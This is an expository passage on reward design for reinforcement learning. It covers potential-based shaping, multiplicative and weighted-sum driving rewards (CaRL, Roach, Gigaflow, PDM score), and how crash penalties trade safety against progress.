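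The shortest-path potential helped with lava because the agent's main difficulty was finding the gap, and the potential led straight through it. The straight-line potential often pointed at the lava. On the wall task, the agent already learned well without help, and runs with either potential had lower averages. Three of the ten shortest-path runs never learned at all. In those runs, an agent that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal, because a negative potential earns a small bonus on every step far from the goal. The researchers don't know why two of ten runs still failed after they shifted the potential to reverse this bonus, which had seemed to explain the failures.

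The theorem also does not protect against a bad task reward. If a car's collision penalty is so small that the car earns more reward by crashing, that will still be true after the designer adds a perfect potential, and the car may just learn this behaviour sooner.

### The humanoid benchmark

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of hint on a simulated MIT Humanoid learning to run. The policy controlled the ten leg joints, and the arms stayed fixed. The baseline reward combined velocity tracking (weight 10) and turning-rate tracking (weight 5) with penalties for effort, abrupt actions, joint limits and termination. They then added three common hints: keep the torso upright, keep the body 0.6 metres high, and keep the legs symmetric and pointing forward.

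In the ordinary version, the robot earns reward for these hints at every step. The published weights add up to 11 points a step for a robot standing in the ideal pose, compared with a maximum of 15 for tracking. In the potential version, each hint becomes a potential and the robot earns only the change in it from one step to the next, so holding the pose earns nothing.

The team trained ten policies with each version and ten without hints, and judged all of them on the baseline reward alone. All three groups reached similar performance. The potential version learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher at the end, but the larger difference was in consistency, with a final variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for ordinary hints and 2.03 for no hints.

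Without hints, the robots tended to run with their legs turned inward, probably because this helped them avoid falling early in training. They kept the habit and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of hint fixed this. Ordinary hints also had a lasting effect on posture. Robots trained with them ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the prescribed 0.6, while those trained with the potential version ran at 0.639. If 0.6 metres was only a guess to get training started, the potential version's result is preferable. A designer who needs the robot to stay at 0.6 metres, perhaps to fit under something, should put the height in the task reward.

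Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each hint from 0.1 to 10 times its nominal value. In the potential version, the weight barely affected performance. With ordinary hints, larger weights made the robot give up baseline reward to collect the hint. The upright hint hurt performance the most, because a running body sways and leans into turns.

This benchmark is good evidence for easier tuning, but it is not a clean test of the theorem. The exact formula made training unstable, so the team set γ to 1 in the shaping terms while PPO kept a discount factor of 0.99. The potentials then no longer cancel completely. Over a long episode, the discounted sum is

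−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × (the discounted sum of the ordinary hint)

With γ at 0.99, a potential hint of weight 1 therefore has the same effect on the best policy as an ordinary hint of weight 0.01. Even at ten times its nominal weight, the potential version of the upright hint pulled the best policy towards an upright torso only one-fiftieth as strongly as the ordinary version did at its nominal weight of 5. Some of the insensitivity therefore comes from how the comparison was set up.

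### Later work on robots

In their 2024 survey of legged locomotion, Ha and colleagues present potential-based rewards as an easier alternative to manual tuning, citing the humanoid benchmark. But most terms in the walking-robot reward lists described earlier are not potential-based.

*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used potential differences to train a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. A network learned to score the robot's state, and the reward was the change in that score from one step to the next. On all four terrains, rewarding the change worked much better than rewarding the score itself. When the team converted two competing rewards to differences in the same way, training often became unstable or stopped improving early.

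Chen and colleagues used the difference as the entire reward instead of adding it to a task reward as a hint. With the exact formula, everything would cancel and the robot would have no reason to prefer one gait to another. Their version leaves out γ, as the humanoid benchmark did, so it keeps a small preference for high-scoring states. Their result is about making a learned score easier to train on, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

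Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a 2026 study of drones flying among obstacles at 9 metres per second. The drones never succeeded when the reward used straight-line distance, but succeeded 44 percent of the time when it used shortest-path distance. That study did not use the exact potential formula either, so it supports measuring distance around obstacles more than it supports the theorem.

Another option is to use ordinary hints and then remove them. *SHOES* (2026) first trains a four-legged robot's policy with the usual shaping terms for posture and gait, then freezes that network and trains an addition to it online with every shaping term's weight set to zero. When the terms were kept in the second stage, the policy collapsed into standing still or walking very cautiously.

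*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2022 algorithm that gradually shrinks the hints to nothing by the end of training. The researchers who developed that algorithm had found that a 2015 method for converting any reward into potential form could change the best policy after all.

### Hints in driving rewards

Knox and colleagues' survey found shaping in 13 of 19 driving papers, but little use of the theorem. Of the eight papers they examined closely, only two acknowledged using shaping, and none discussed policy invariance or any other guarantee. None of the eight separated the hints from the task reward, so nobody can check whether a hint has changed the best policy.

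The left column below lists hints from the surveyed papers. The example of the lane-change penalty's danger comes from Knox and colleagues, and the other cases are simple illustrations.

| Hint | When following it is harmful |
|---|---|
| Penalty for changing lanes | A pedestrian or driver nearby is behaving unpredictably, and the next lane is free |
| Penalty for leaving the lane's centre | A cyclist needs more room |
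| Penalty for entering the oncoming lane | A broken-down lorry blocks the car's own lane |
| Penalty for steering | Someone steps into the road |
| Penalty for waiting at a stop sign with right of way | Another driver fails to stop |
| Penalty for having the turn signal on | Other drivers need to know where the car is going |
| Reward for overtaking | The vehicle ahead is slowing for a crossing |
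| Reward for distance from other vehicles | The car has to merge into dense traffic |

Jaritz and colleagues used one of these hints to train a car in a racing game, with a reward that fell as the car moved away from the middle of the track. They reported that the car did not find the best racing lines, partly because it always tried to stay in the centre. A potential based on distance from the centre would have offset the penalty whenever the car came back.

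The overtaking reward in the paper by Min and colleagues resembles the bicycle's bonus. The car gains 0.5 points for passing another vehicle and loses nothing when a vehicle passes it. It could in principle drop back and pass the same vehicle repeatedly, although it would lose some of its speed reward each time.

The simplest way to avoid such problems is to leave the hints out. Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a documentation page for a highway-driving simulator, explains that the simulator's designers chose not to reward keeping a safe distance. The policy should learn to keep one because the vehicle ahead might brake at any time. It will learn this only if vehicles brake sharply often enough in training and the collision penalty is large enough to matter.

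Potential form can also be the wrong choice. The 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator penalised the *change* in how much of the car overlapped the oncoming lane, with a weight of −2. A car that moves fully into that lane loses 2 points and gets them back when it returns. Apart from discounting, it loses no more for driving a kilometre on the wrong side than for crossing the line briefly. Giving the points back is reasonable if the penalty is only a hint about where to drive. If driving on the wrong side is itself harmful, the car should keep losing points while it stays there.

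## How is a reward for driving written, and how detailed should it be?

Designing a driving reward starts with listing what makes one drive better than another. Knox and colleagues list eight attributes: progress to the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obeying the law, fuel consumption, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car, from nearby cyclists to the climate. Few researchers measure that much. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed around 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator and found that the most common measures were success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score, none of which covers fuel or wear.

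If a reward omits something important, the policy that maximises it can be absurd. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier system whose reward penalised only collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward is never to move. The system learned to drive only because its designers also trained it to imitate human drivers, and because the other cars were replayed from recordings and would hit a stationary car.

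Items can also overlap. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts the damage to the car twice. Knox and colleagues suggest removing the repair cost from the collision penalty, so that the repair term covers all damage and wear and the collision term covers only harm to others.

### Why even progress is hard to measure

Progress looks like the easiest item to put into a formula. At each step, the car earns the share of the route it has just covered, so a completed trip adds up to 1.

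Knox and colleagues test this formula on two imaginary policies. One always stops exactly halfway along the route, while the other completes half of its trips and declines to start the rest. Both average 0.5, but they would much rather use a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them off halfway to work.

Rewarding only arrival would separate the two policies, giving them average rewards of 0 and 0.5. But a drop-off one street from the destination would earn no more than never leaving, and an untrained policy would have almost nothing to learn from. A designer could add a bonus for arrival to the reward for progress, but the right size for the bonus depends on the passenger. Someone on the way to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses far more from a halfway stop than someone who wants a snack, and the car usually can't distinguish between them.

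Breaking the law is even harder to score, because it can lead to a fine, hours lost in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious way to put these on a common scale. Even the treatment of red lights varies between existing benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, point out that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives, ignores red lights. Jaeger and colleagues explain that human drivers in nuPlan's data are regularly recorded as crossing red lights and stop signs, partly because of labelling errors, so a rule against it would penalise even a perfect copy of the human drive.

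Comfort depends on what passengers feel, and late braking can frighten them even when the driver has already seen the hazard. A simulator has no passengers, so designers usually substitute limits on acceleration and on *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. nuPlan's limits come from human driving data and allow braking at up to about 4 m/s² without a comfort penalty. CARLA has no human reference for its simulated vehicles, so Jaeger and colleagues chose wide limits, including 20 m/s² for braking. That is about twice what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road, so the braking limit restricts almost nothing.

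### Early driving rewards

The 2017 CARLA paper used a weighted sum of five terms:

R = 1000Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is the progress towards the goal during the step, in kilometres, and Δv is the change in speed, in km/h. Δc is the collision damage added during the step. Δs and Δo are the changes in the fraction of the car that overlaps the pavement and the oncoming lane, respectively.

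Every metre of progress earns 1 point. Accelerating from rest to 50 km/h earns 2.5 points, and braking back to rest loses them. If a drive begins and ends at rest in the correct lane, the speed, pavement and lane terms all cancel, apart from the effect of discounting, and the total reward is the points for progress minus the penalty for damage. Over a whole trip, the formula therefore measures only two of the eight items on Knox and colleagues' list, despite its apparent detail.

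In 2018 the British company Wayve trained a real car to follow a lane with an even shorter reward. The reward at each moment was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took over. Speed added up over time is distance, so the return was the distance driven before the driver intervened. Most of the definition of good driving therefore depended on the safety driver's judgement rather than the formula.

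According to Jaeger and colleagues, rewards this simple had worked only where there were no other moving road users. In traffic, a car must often slow down now to avoid a crash several seconds later, and a reward for speed does little to help an untrained policy discover this.

Researchers responded by adding guidance at every step. Roach, a 2021 system that learned to drive in CARLA with PPO, earned reward for staying close to a desired speed, position and heading. A hand-written, rule-based planner computed these values from exact information about the simulated traffic. A similar reward from 2020 had produced the first policy to learn from scratch in CARLA's reactive traffic, and the design became the usual one for the simulator.

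Jaeger and colleagues give formulas for a later reward of this family in their reconstruction of Think2Drive, a 2024 system. The speed term is

1 − |v − v_target| / 7.5

and the target speed is

v_target = 0.8 × speed limit × clip(d − m, 0, 12.5) / 12.5

where d is the distance in metres to whatever the car must stop for, and m is a safety margin: 8 metres for a vehicle, 4 for a red light and 2.5 for a stop sign. The clip function keeps its value between 0 and 12.5, so the target falls steadily over the last 12.5 metres before the margin. Further terms reward distance travelled and penalise steering and straying from the route.

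On a road with a 50 km/h limit, the target speed is 40 km/h when the way is clear and 20 km/h when a stopped vehicle is 14.25 metres ahead. The car earns the full point for matching the target speed even when it is zero, so a car waiting 8 metres behind a stopped vehicle earns the full point at every step.

This gives the policy feedback on every action, but the feedback is only as good as the planner. To follow the target exactly while approaching that stopped vehicle, the car would have to wait until it was 20.5 metres away and then brake at almost 10 m/s², which is an emergency stop. A careful driver would brake earlier and more gently, but would lose reward for spending several seconds below the target speed.

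Jaeger and colleagues object more generally that a reward that treats a planner's decisions as ideal limits how well the policy can drive, because the policy loses points wherever it drives better than the planner. Roach's designers acknowledged that their planner sometimes gave higher rewards to worse situations. Their system also ended the episode if the car strayed more than 3.5 metres from the planned lane, so the policy could not choose a lane to suit the traffic. Such a reward can also make waiting more rewarding than driving, and early in training some Roach policies stopped at green lights.

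### Adding terms or multiplying them

In a weighted sum, a good result on one term can make up for a bad result on another. That is reasonable for comfort and travel time, but a comfortable ride should not make up for hitting a person. One alternative is to multiply the score by a factor that becomes zero after a collision.

The PDM score has this form. It comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark in which a driving model looks at a recorded real scene and proposes a path for the next four seconds. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MTDrive*, write the score as

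PDM score = NC × DAC × weighted average of (EP, TTC, C)

NC stands for no collisions and DAC for staying within the drivable area. EP is progress, C is comfort, and TTC is *time to collision*, meaning a sufficient safety margin to other vehicles. If the path causes a serious collision, NC is 0, which makes the whole score 0 however smooth and quick the path is.

nuPlan's score for whole drives has the same structure, with a speed-limit term added to the average. The weights are 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision, 4 for the speed limit and 2 for comfort. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. One car brakes hard, narrowly misses the pedestrian and then waits, covering only 30 percent of the expected distance. Another car hits the pedestrian and drives on smoothly. The table compares nuPlan's product with a plain sum that adds collision avoidance as a fifth term, also with weight 5.

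| | Brakes and waits | Hits the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 1 | 0 |
| Progress (weight 5) | 0.3 | 1 |
| Time to collision (weight 5) | 0 | 0 |
| Speed limit (weight 4) | 1 | 1 |
| Comfort (weight 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Sum, divided by 21 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Product | 1 × 0.34 = 0.34 | 0 × 0.69 = 0 |

The sum ranks the collision slightly higher. Raising the collision weight above 5.5 would correct this case, but only a weight above 16, the total of all the other weights, would prevent such a reversal in every case. The product prevents it without using a weight.

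The product cannot rank bad outcomes. A slow scrape against another car and a crash at full speed both score zero, so a car that can no longer avoid a collision gains no reward by braking. This also affects training in *CARE-Drive* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which samples eight possible paths for each scene and favours those that score above a baseline. In part of the training, that baseline is the average score of the eight paths. If all eight hit another road user, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from the scene about which path was least bad.

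This matters less when the policy already drives fairly well. Ma and colleagues and Li and colleagues both train their models to imitate recorded human paths before using the PDM score as a training reward. In *CARE-Drive*, the model scored 86.5 out of 100 after imitation training, and the later stages raised its score to 88.8.

Both teams also add something to the product. In *MTDrive*, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, writes out a path, receives written feedback about problems such as a predicted collision, and tries again. Its reward is 0.8 times the PDM score plus 0.2 times a score for correctly formatted output. A path that ends in a collision can still earn 0.2 for its formatting. This helps keep the output correctly formatted, but it also lets a good score slightly offset a bad one, which the product alone prevents.

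Ma and colleagues add a progress bonus only when a path passes every check on collisions, road boundaries, time to collision and comfort. The bonus is EP(2 − EP), where EP is the path's progress score, so compliant paths with scores of 0.6 and 0.9 get bonuses of 0.84 and 0.99. They use the bonus only in the second round of reinforcement learning for the car's positions, after a first round on the plain PDM score. Those two rounds, together with some supervised training, added 1.1 points to the test score, but that figure does not isolate the bonus's contribution.

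### CaRL: route completion with deductions

A PDM score covers one four-second plan. In *CaRL*, Jaeger and colleagues apply multiplication at every step of a drive that may last several minutes. The reward at step t is

r_t = RC_t × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

where RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step, each p is a penalty factor between 0 and 1, and T is a penalty when the episode ends badly. Route completion is the only source of reward, and an entire route contains 100 points.

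In CARLA, the reward has these deductions:

| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| Collision or running a red light | Ends the episode and subtracts 1 point |
| Leaving the road, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 m from the route, or standing for more than 90 s | Ends the episode |
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | Multiplies the reward by 0 |
| Driving away from the lane's centre, except in junctions | Factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
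| Speeding | Factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| A forecast collision within the next second | Multiplies by 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Exceeding any of six comfort limits | Each takes 1/12 off the factor for the next 500 steps |

A car that covers 1 metre of a 1 km route in one step earns 0.1 points if it drives perfectly. If it is 4 km/h over the speed limit and has recently exceeded two comfort limits, it earns 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.83, or about 0.04 points. A car that stands still earns nothing, however comfortable or well centred it is. This is the main difference from Roach's reward, which gives even a stationary car points for good position and heading.

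The penalty for a collision is only 1 point, but the car also loses every point it could have earned on the rest of the route. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small so that an untrained car, which crashes often, does not learn to avoid driving. A factor that an untrained car can't avoid triggering, such as the one for comfort, must stay above zero, or the car would earn nothing from its early attempts. The reward has no term for speed because discounting already makes later progress worth less.

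This reward is simpler than Roach's in one important way, since it needs no planner to work out how the car should drive. But it has more conditions, with six ways to end an episode early and five penalty factors, one of which contains six comfort limits. The factor for staying near the lane's centre gives the policy a hint about how to drive, although Jaeger and colleagues say the reward specifies only what to do. They included this factor because the policy otherwise learned to treat the road as one open surface, with no lanes.

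Without discounting, the reward also doesn't distinguish a car that always stops halfway along its route from a car that completes half of its routes and never starts the others. Both get 50 points on average.

### Mini-batches and local optima

Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards on 36 routes in CARLA, each 1 to 2 km long with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. They also varied the size of the *mini-batch*, the number of recorded time steps that PPO averages over before each change to the network. Each score in the table is an average over five training runs.

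| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

At the smaller size, Roach's guidance helped, as earlier researchers would have expected. At the larger size, the Roach policy almost completely failed, and the simple reward gave the best result of the four. The standard deviation across the simple reward's runs also fell from 11 points to 3.

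Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to a *local optimum* in the Roach reward, meaning behavior that no small change improves even though very different behavior would score higher. On many routes, the policy learned not to drive. A parked car keeps its rewards for position and heading and loses only some of its speed reward, while a car that starts to move before the policy has learned to steer soon loses the position and heading rewards too. Small mini-batches give noisy estimates of which change is best, and this noise can push a policy out of the local optimum, while larger mini-batches average the noise out. The role of noise is a hypothesis that Jaeger and colleagues did not test separately.

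The Roach policy may have been slow to learn rather than stuck. Jaeger and colleagues enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much experience before each round of updates, so the same total experience gave a quarter as many updates. By the end of training, the Roach policy had started to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. They do not report a longer run with the Roach reward, which could show whether the policy was slow or stuck. The CaRL policy improved despite having fewer updates, so the simple reward has a practical advantage at this mini-batch size under either explanation.

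CaRL's nuPlan work gives better evidence that a reward can encourage a car not to drive. A second version of CaRL was trained there on a weighted sum of route completion, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, in the benchmark's own ratio of 5:5:4:2. A stationary car satisfies everything except route completion, so it earns 11 of the 16 points, or 69 percent. In preliminary experiments in CARLA, this reward made performance worse because of the incentive not to drive.

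On nuPlan, though, the sum scored higher than the product, 93.1 against 90.6, in traffic that reacts to the car. Part of the gain may come from training on twice as much experience. Jaeger and colleagues explain that a nuPlan episode starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed, and that a car that stops may be hit by replayed traffic, so the policy cannot settle into standing still. Their experiments therefore don't show that sums are worse in general, but a sum is risky when an untrained policy can easily collect most of it by doing nothing.

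The original CaRL reward also needed an addition on nuPlan. Each episode there lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and a car that has finished has no more reward to lose by crashing. Policies drove aggressively to complete the route and did less to avoid collisions. CaRL therefore added a survival bonus worth 60 of the 100 available points, spread evenly over the episode, and cut route completion to the other 40. A stationary car that nobody hits would collect 60 points, so route completion was no longer the only or the largest source of reward on nuPlan.

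### Ten million steps and 300 million

Large mini-batches mainly make training faster, because many simulators can collect experience at once and the computer can process it in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues trained the final version of CaRL on 300 million steps with mini-batches of 16,384, which took a week on a server with eight graphics cards. This version reached a driving score of 64.

The extra training improved the score by more than the rise from 38 to 64 suggests. Between the two experiments, the team also made changes that included widening the policy's view and no longer drawing the route outside junctions. With 10 million steps, those changes lowered the score to 31. Extra experience and larger mini-batches therefore raised it by 33 points, from 31 to 64. The experiment increased both together, so it does not separate their effects.

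Roach scored 22 on the same routes with its original training settings, and a network trained to imitate a rule-based planner scored 62. The planner itself scored 73, but it had privileged information about which dangerous situation was coming and special rules for some of these situations. The reward may explain only part of CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach, because the two systems also differed in their settings, their view of the road and the amount of training. Nobody has trained a policy on Roach's reward for 300 million steps with small mini-batches. Doing so would be slow, but it would show how much of the gap the reward explains.

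Jaeger and colleagues caution that a reward with few local hints might be harder to optimise with algorithms that learn mainly from one step to the next, such as soft actor-critic. Such a reward suits PPO because PPO evaluates an action by adding up rewards over many later steps.

### Gigaflow: a different reward for every car

CaRL tries to remove most of the trade-offs from the reward, while Gigaflow, a self-play system by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, keeps them and varies them. At the start of each episode, every simulated car gets its own random reward weights, which the policy receives as part of its input. This technique is called *reward conditioning*. One network learns to drive cautiously when the collision weight is high and to take risks when it is low, so an engineer can choose a driving style after training by setting the weights.

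The reward has ten terms, counting the two lane terms separately:

| Term | Effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for reaching a waypoint or the final goal, within a radius of 2 to 12 m | 1 |
| Collision | Penalty, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | Penalty | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Penalty for high acceleration or jerk | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | Penalty for facing or driving against traffic, small reward for driving parallel to the lane | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
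| Lane centre | Penalty for distance from a preferred line in the lane, small reward for being near it | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Forward speed | Reward per second above 2.5 m/s in the lane's direction | 0.0025 |
| Reversing | Penalty per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Red light | Penalty for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 |
| Time | Penalty per second, except when standing still | 0.000025 |

Random weights also produce varied traffic. Some cars are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the flow. Each car receives its own weights but not those of the cars around it, so it has to learn to cope with drivers with unknown priorities.

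Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained the policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in under ten days on eight graphics cards. In tests in their own simulator, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). For reference, they note that American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash.

The two figures are not comparable, because the test was much easier than a real road. Copies of the same policy drove all the cars, each with the collision, off-road and red-light weights at their maximum. The team also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement used in training, let each car make 15 decisions a second instead of about three, and made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side. The result shows that the policy rarely makes a mistake among equally careful copies of itself. The team's tests on other benchmarks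 are better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar traffic. The policy scored 93.8 on nuPlan without training on any of that benchmark's data.

### Is the Gigaflow reward minimalistic?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward function "minimalistic", but it has ten terms, two more than the Unitree A1's walking reward, and some of them are hints. They report that the forward-speed term speeds up early learning and helps cars avoid gridlock, which makes it at least partly a shaping reward. Its weight is small, but an episode lasts up to 360 seconds, so a car that keeps moving can earn 0.0025 × 360 = 0.9 points from it, almost as much as it gets for reaching a goal.

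The description is fairer if it refers to what the designers left out. The reward contains no target speed from a rule-based planner and no comparison with human driving, and nobody scripted the situations the cars meet. The cars learned zipper merges, three-point turns and detours around accidents without a reward term for any of these.

Some of the design work went into the simulator instead of the reward. Red lights last at most 10 seconds in training because future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step. A 10-second wait delays the next goal by 33 steps and reduces its value by about 3 percent, while a 60-second wait would reduce it by 18 percent. With a 60-second wait, one goal ahead and an empty junction, a car would gain by running the light whenever its red-light weight was below 0.18. The short lights keep law-abiding cars from learning that running a light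 increases their return. The trained policy still waited at the longer lights it occasionally met in benchmarks.

Jaeger and colleagues object that reward conditioning only postpones the choice of weights, because someone still has to tune the inputs after training to get a good driver. They add that learning so many driving styles may take more experience. Their policy, tuned for nuPlan, came within a point of Gigaflow's score on that benchmark after 1 billion steps, compared with Gigaflow's 1 trillion. However, the two systems used similar amounts of compute in total because Gigaflow's simulator is much faster, and conditioning is only one difference between them.

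The designer must also choose the ranges before training. The range for lane direction spans a factor of 100, and its lower end determines how often other cars meet someone driving the wrong way. If the ranges were too narrow, every car would drive politely, and training would be poor preparation for real roads. Very wide ranges would use much of the training on driving styles that no one will select.

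Choosing weights after training nevertheless takes much less computation than choosing them before, because each new setting can be tried by running the finished policy instead of training another. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran 200 random settings through nuPlan scenes to find which inputs changed the car's path most. The preferred position within the lane had the largest effect, followed by the goal radius, and the collision weight was not among the top six. They suggest adjusting the inputs until the policy matches recordings of an ideal human driver.

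Knox and colleagues see a similar advantage in methods that let the weights be set after learning, since some of the right weights change over time. If petrol becomes more expensive, the owner can raise the weight on fuel without retraining the car. This would not work with Gigaflow, because none of its ten reward terms measures fuel.

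## How should safety be weighed against progress?

The weights in a driving reward determine how much risk the car should take for a given amount of progress, but designers often haven't worked out how much that is. Knox and colleagues worked it out for published rewards. They surveyed 19 papers, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and arbitrarily chose 10 to examine closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, so the team wrote to the papers' researchers for the missing details. They could then calculate returns for nine of the 10 rewards. The tenth came from a task in which a collision appears to be impossible.

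### A crash halfway or a parked car

The first test compares two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards give the crash a higher return. The table shows undiscounted returns for six of the nine.

| Reward | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Completes the route |
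|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA paper (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, city driving in CARLA | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Jianyu Chen and colleagues, a roundabout in CARLA | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Jaritz and colleagues, a racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving through crowds | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Isele and colleagues, crossing junctions | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Knox and colleagues give −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but their formula yields about −2,342, which matches the risk figure they report.

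The first four rewards fail because they give far more points for progress or speed than they subtract for a crash. The CARLA paper's reward subtracts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, which the car earns back with a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. CIRL rewards speed ten times a second, so a car at 60 km/h earns 600 points per second. It loses 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, which it earns back in a sixth of a second at that speed.

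The racing game's reward has no collision penalty, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Six of the other eight rewards fail.

A reward can fail this test and still produce a car that avoids crashes. In every row of the table, completing the route scores best, so the reward favors arriving safely when the car can. CaRL's 1-point collision penalty fails too, because the crash earns 49 points and staying parked earns 0. The ranking matters when the car cannot count on arriving, for example in a snowstorm that would keep a sensible human driver at home. Under any of the seven failing rewards, setting off scores higher than staying parked even if the car is certain to crash halfway.

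### How many crashes are acceptable?

The second test finds the level of risk at which driving and staying parked are equally good. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, this *indifference point* satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a 10 km route earns 100 points if the car completes it and 0 if the car stays parked. A crash halfway earns 50 points for progress minus a penalty P. The equation becomes

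0 = 100p + (1 − p)(50 − P), so p / (1 − p) = (P − 50) / 100

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash. Each successful trip covers 10 km and each crashed trip covers 5 km, so the distance per crash is

10 × (P − 50) / 100 + 5 = P / 10 km

Calculating the distance needed to offset a crash gives the same answer. The car earns 10 points per kilometre, so it must drive P/10 km to make up for a crash penalty of P. With P = 200, it breaks even at one crash every 20 km, or three successful trips for every two crashes. To move the break-even point to one crash per million kilometres, P has to be 10 million, which is 100,000 times the reward for a completed trip.

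Only the last two rewards in the table passed the first test. Their indifference points are one crash every 1.02 km for LeTS-Drive and every 0.11 km for Isele and colleagues. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. The LeTS-Drive reward, the strictest of the nine, still favours driving over parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as those teenagers.

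The exact distances depend on details that have little to do with safety. LeTS-Drive subtracts 0.1 points for every tenth of a second, so a parked car loses 120 points by the 120-second time limit. With a 60-second limit, it would lose only 60, and the indifference point would move from 1.02 to about 3.2 km per crash. The human figures also leave out minor bumps that nobody reported to the police, but neither correction is large enough to close a 2,000-fold gap.

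The indifference point is the worst driving that still earns as much reward as parking. A trained car may drive much better, but the same penalty also affects its choices on the road. With P = 200, a car that crashes halfway loses 250 points, 200 from the penalty and 50 that it would have earned on the rest of the trip. If the reward also included points for arriving early, overtaking to gain 3 points would raise the car's expected score even if it added a 1 percent chance of a crash, because that risk loses only 2.5 points on average.

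### Would a large penalty stop the car from moving?

A penalty of 10 million per crash could teach the car to stay parked. An untrained policy might crash once every kilometre, earning 10 points for the distance and losing 10 million for the crash. Parking would score better, but a parked car doesn't collect the experience it needs to improve. CaRL uses a small penalty for this reason.

Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a policy that already drives well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the car improves. They regard the reduced penalty as temporary shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged because training ends on the true reward.

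In the 10 km example, driving beats parking only while P is less than ten times the number of kilometres between crashes:

| Distance between crashes | Largest penalty at which driving still pays |
|---|---|
| 5 km | 50 |
| 1,000 km | 10,000 |
| 1 million km | 10 million |

The table suggests that a good starting policy is not enough to make a strict penalty work. With P at 10 million, even a car that starts out crashing only once every 10,000 km would earn more reward by parking. The designer would probably also need to raise the penalty gradually.

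Neither reply is backed by an experiment. Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to show that a car can learn from a reward that passes their tests. One difficulty is that crashes become rare as the car improves. At one crash per million kilometres, a car completes about 100,000 trips between crashes, so most batches of training data contain no crash. A batch that does contain one includes a penalty as large as the reward for 100,000 successful trips. PPO would therefore get a very noisy estimate of which actions caused the crash.

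### Money as a common unit

The arithmetic shows what a penalty implies, but somebody still has to choose the penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring all outcomes in money, so that the designer can add them up without weights. The return would be the expected change in net profit across everyone the drive affects. The researchers knew of no driving system trained this way.

Governments already assign a monetary value to preventing a death, called the *value of a statistical life*. It is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in its March 2026 version, sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At this value, removing a one-in-a-million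 risk of death is worth $14.20.

The US Department of Transportation's *TIGER BCA Resource Guide* also puts a value on injuries, counting a minor one as 0.003 of a statistical life, a serious one as 0.105 and a critical one as 0.593. At the current value of a statistical life, these come to about $43,000, $1.5 million and $8.4 million.

Progress can also be valued in dollars. A 2026 comparison table from Caltrans, California's transport department, lists the federal value of personal travel time as $21.80 an hour in 2024 dollars. The value of a statistical life for that year was $13.7 million, which equals about 628,000 hours, or 72 years, of one passenger's time. At these values, getting one passenger to work a minute sooner is worth 36 cents, which would justify an added risk of death of about 1 in 38 million. A designer would be unlikely to find that exchange rate by adjusting reward weights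 and watching the car drive.

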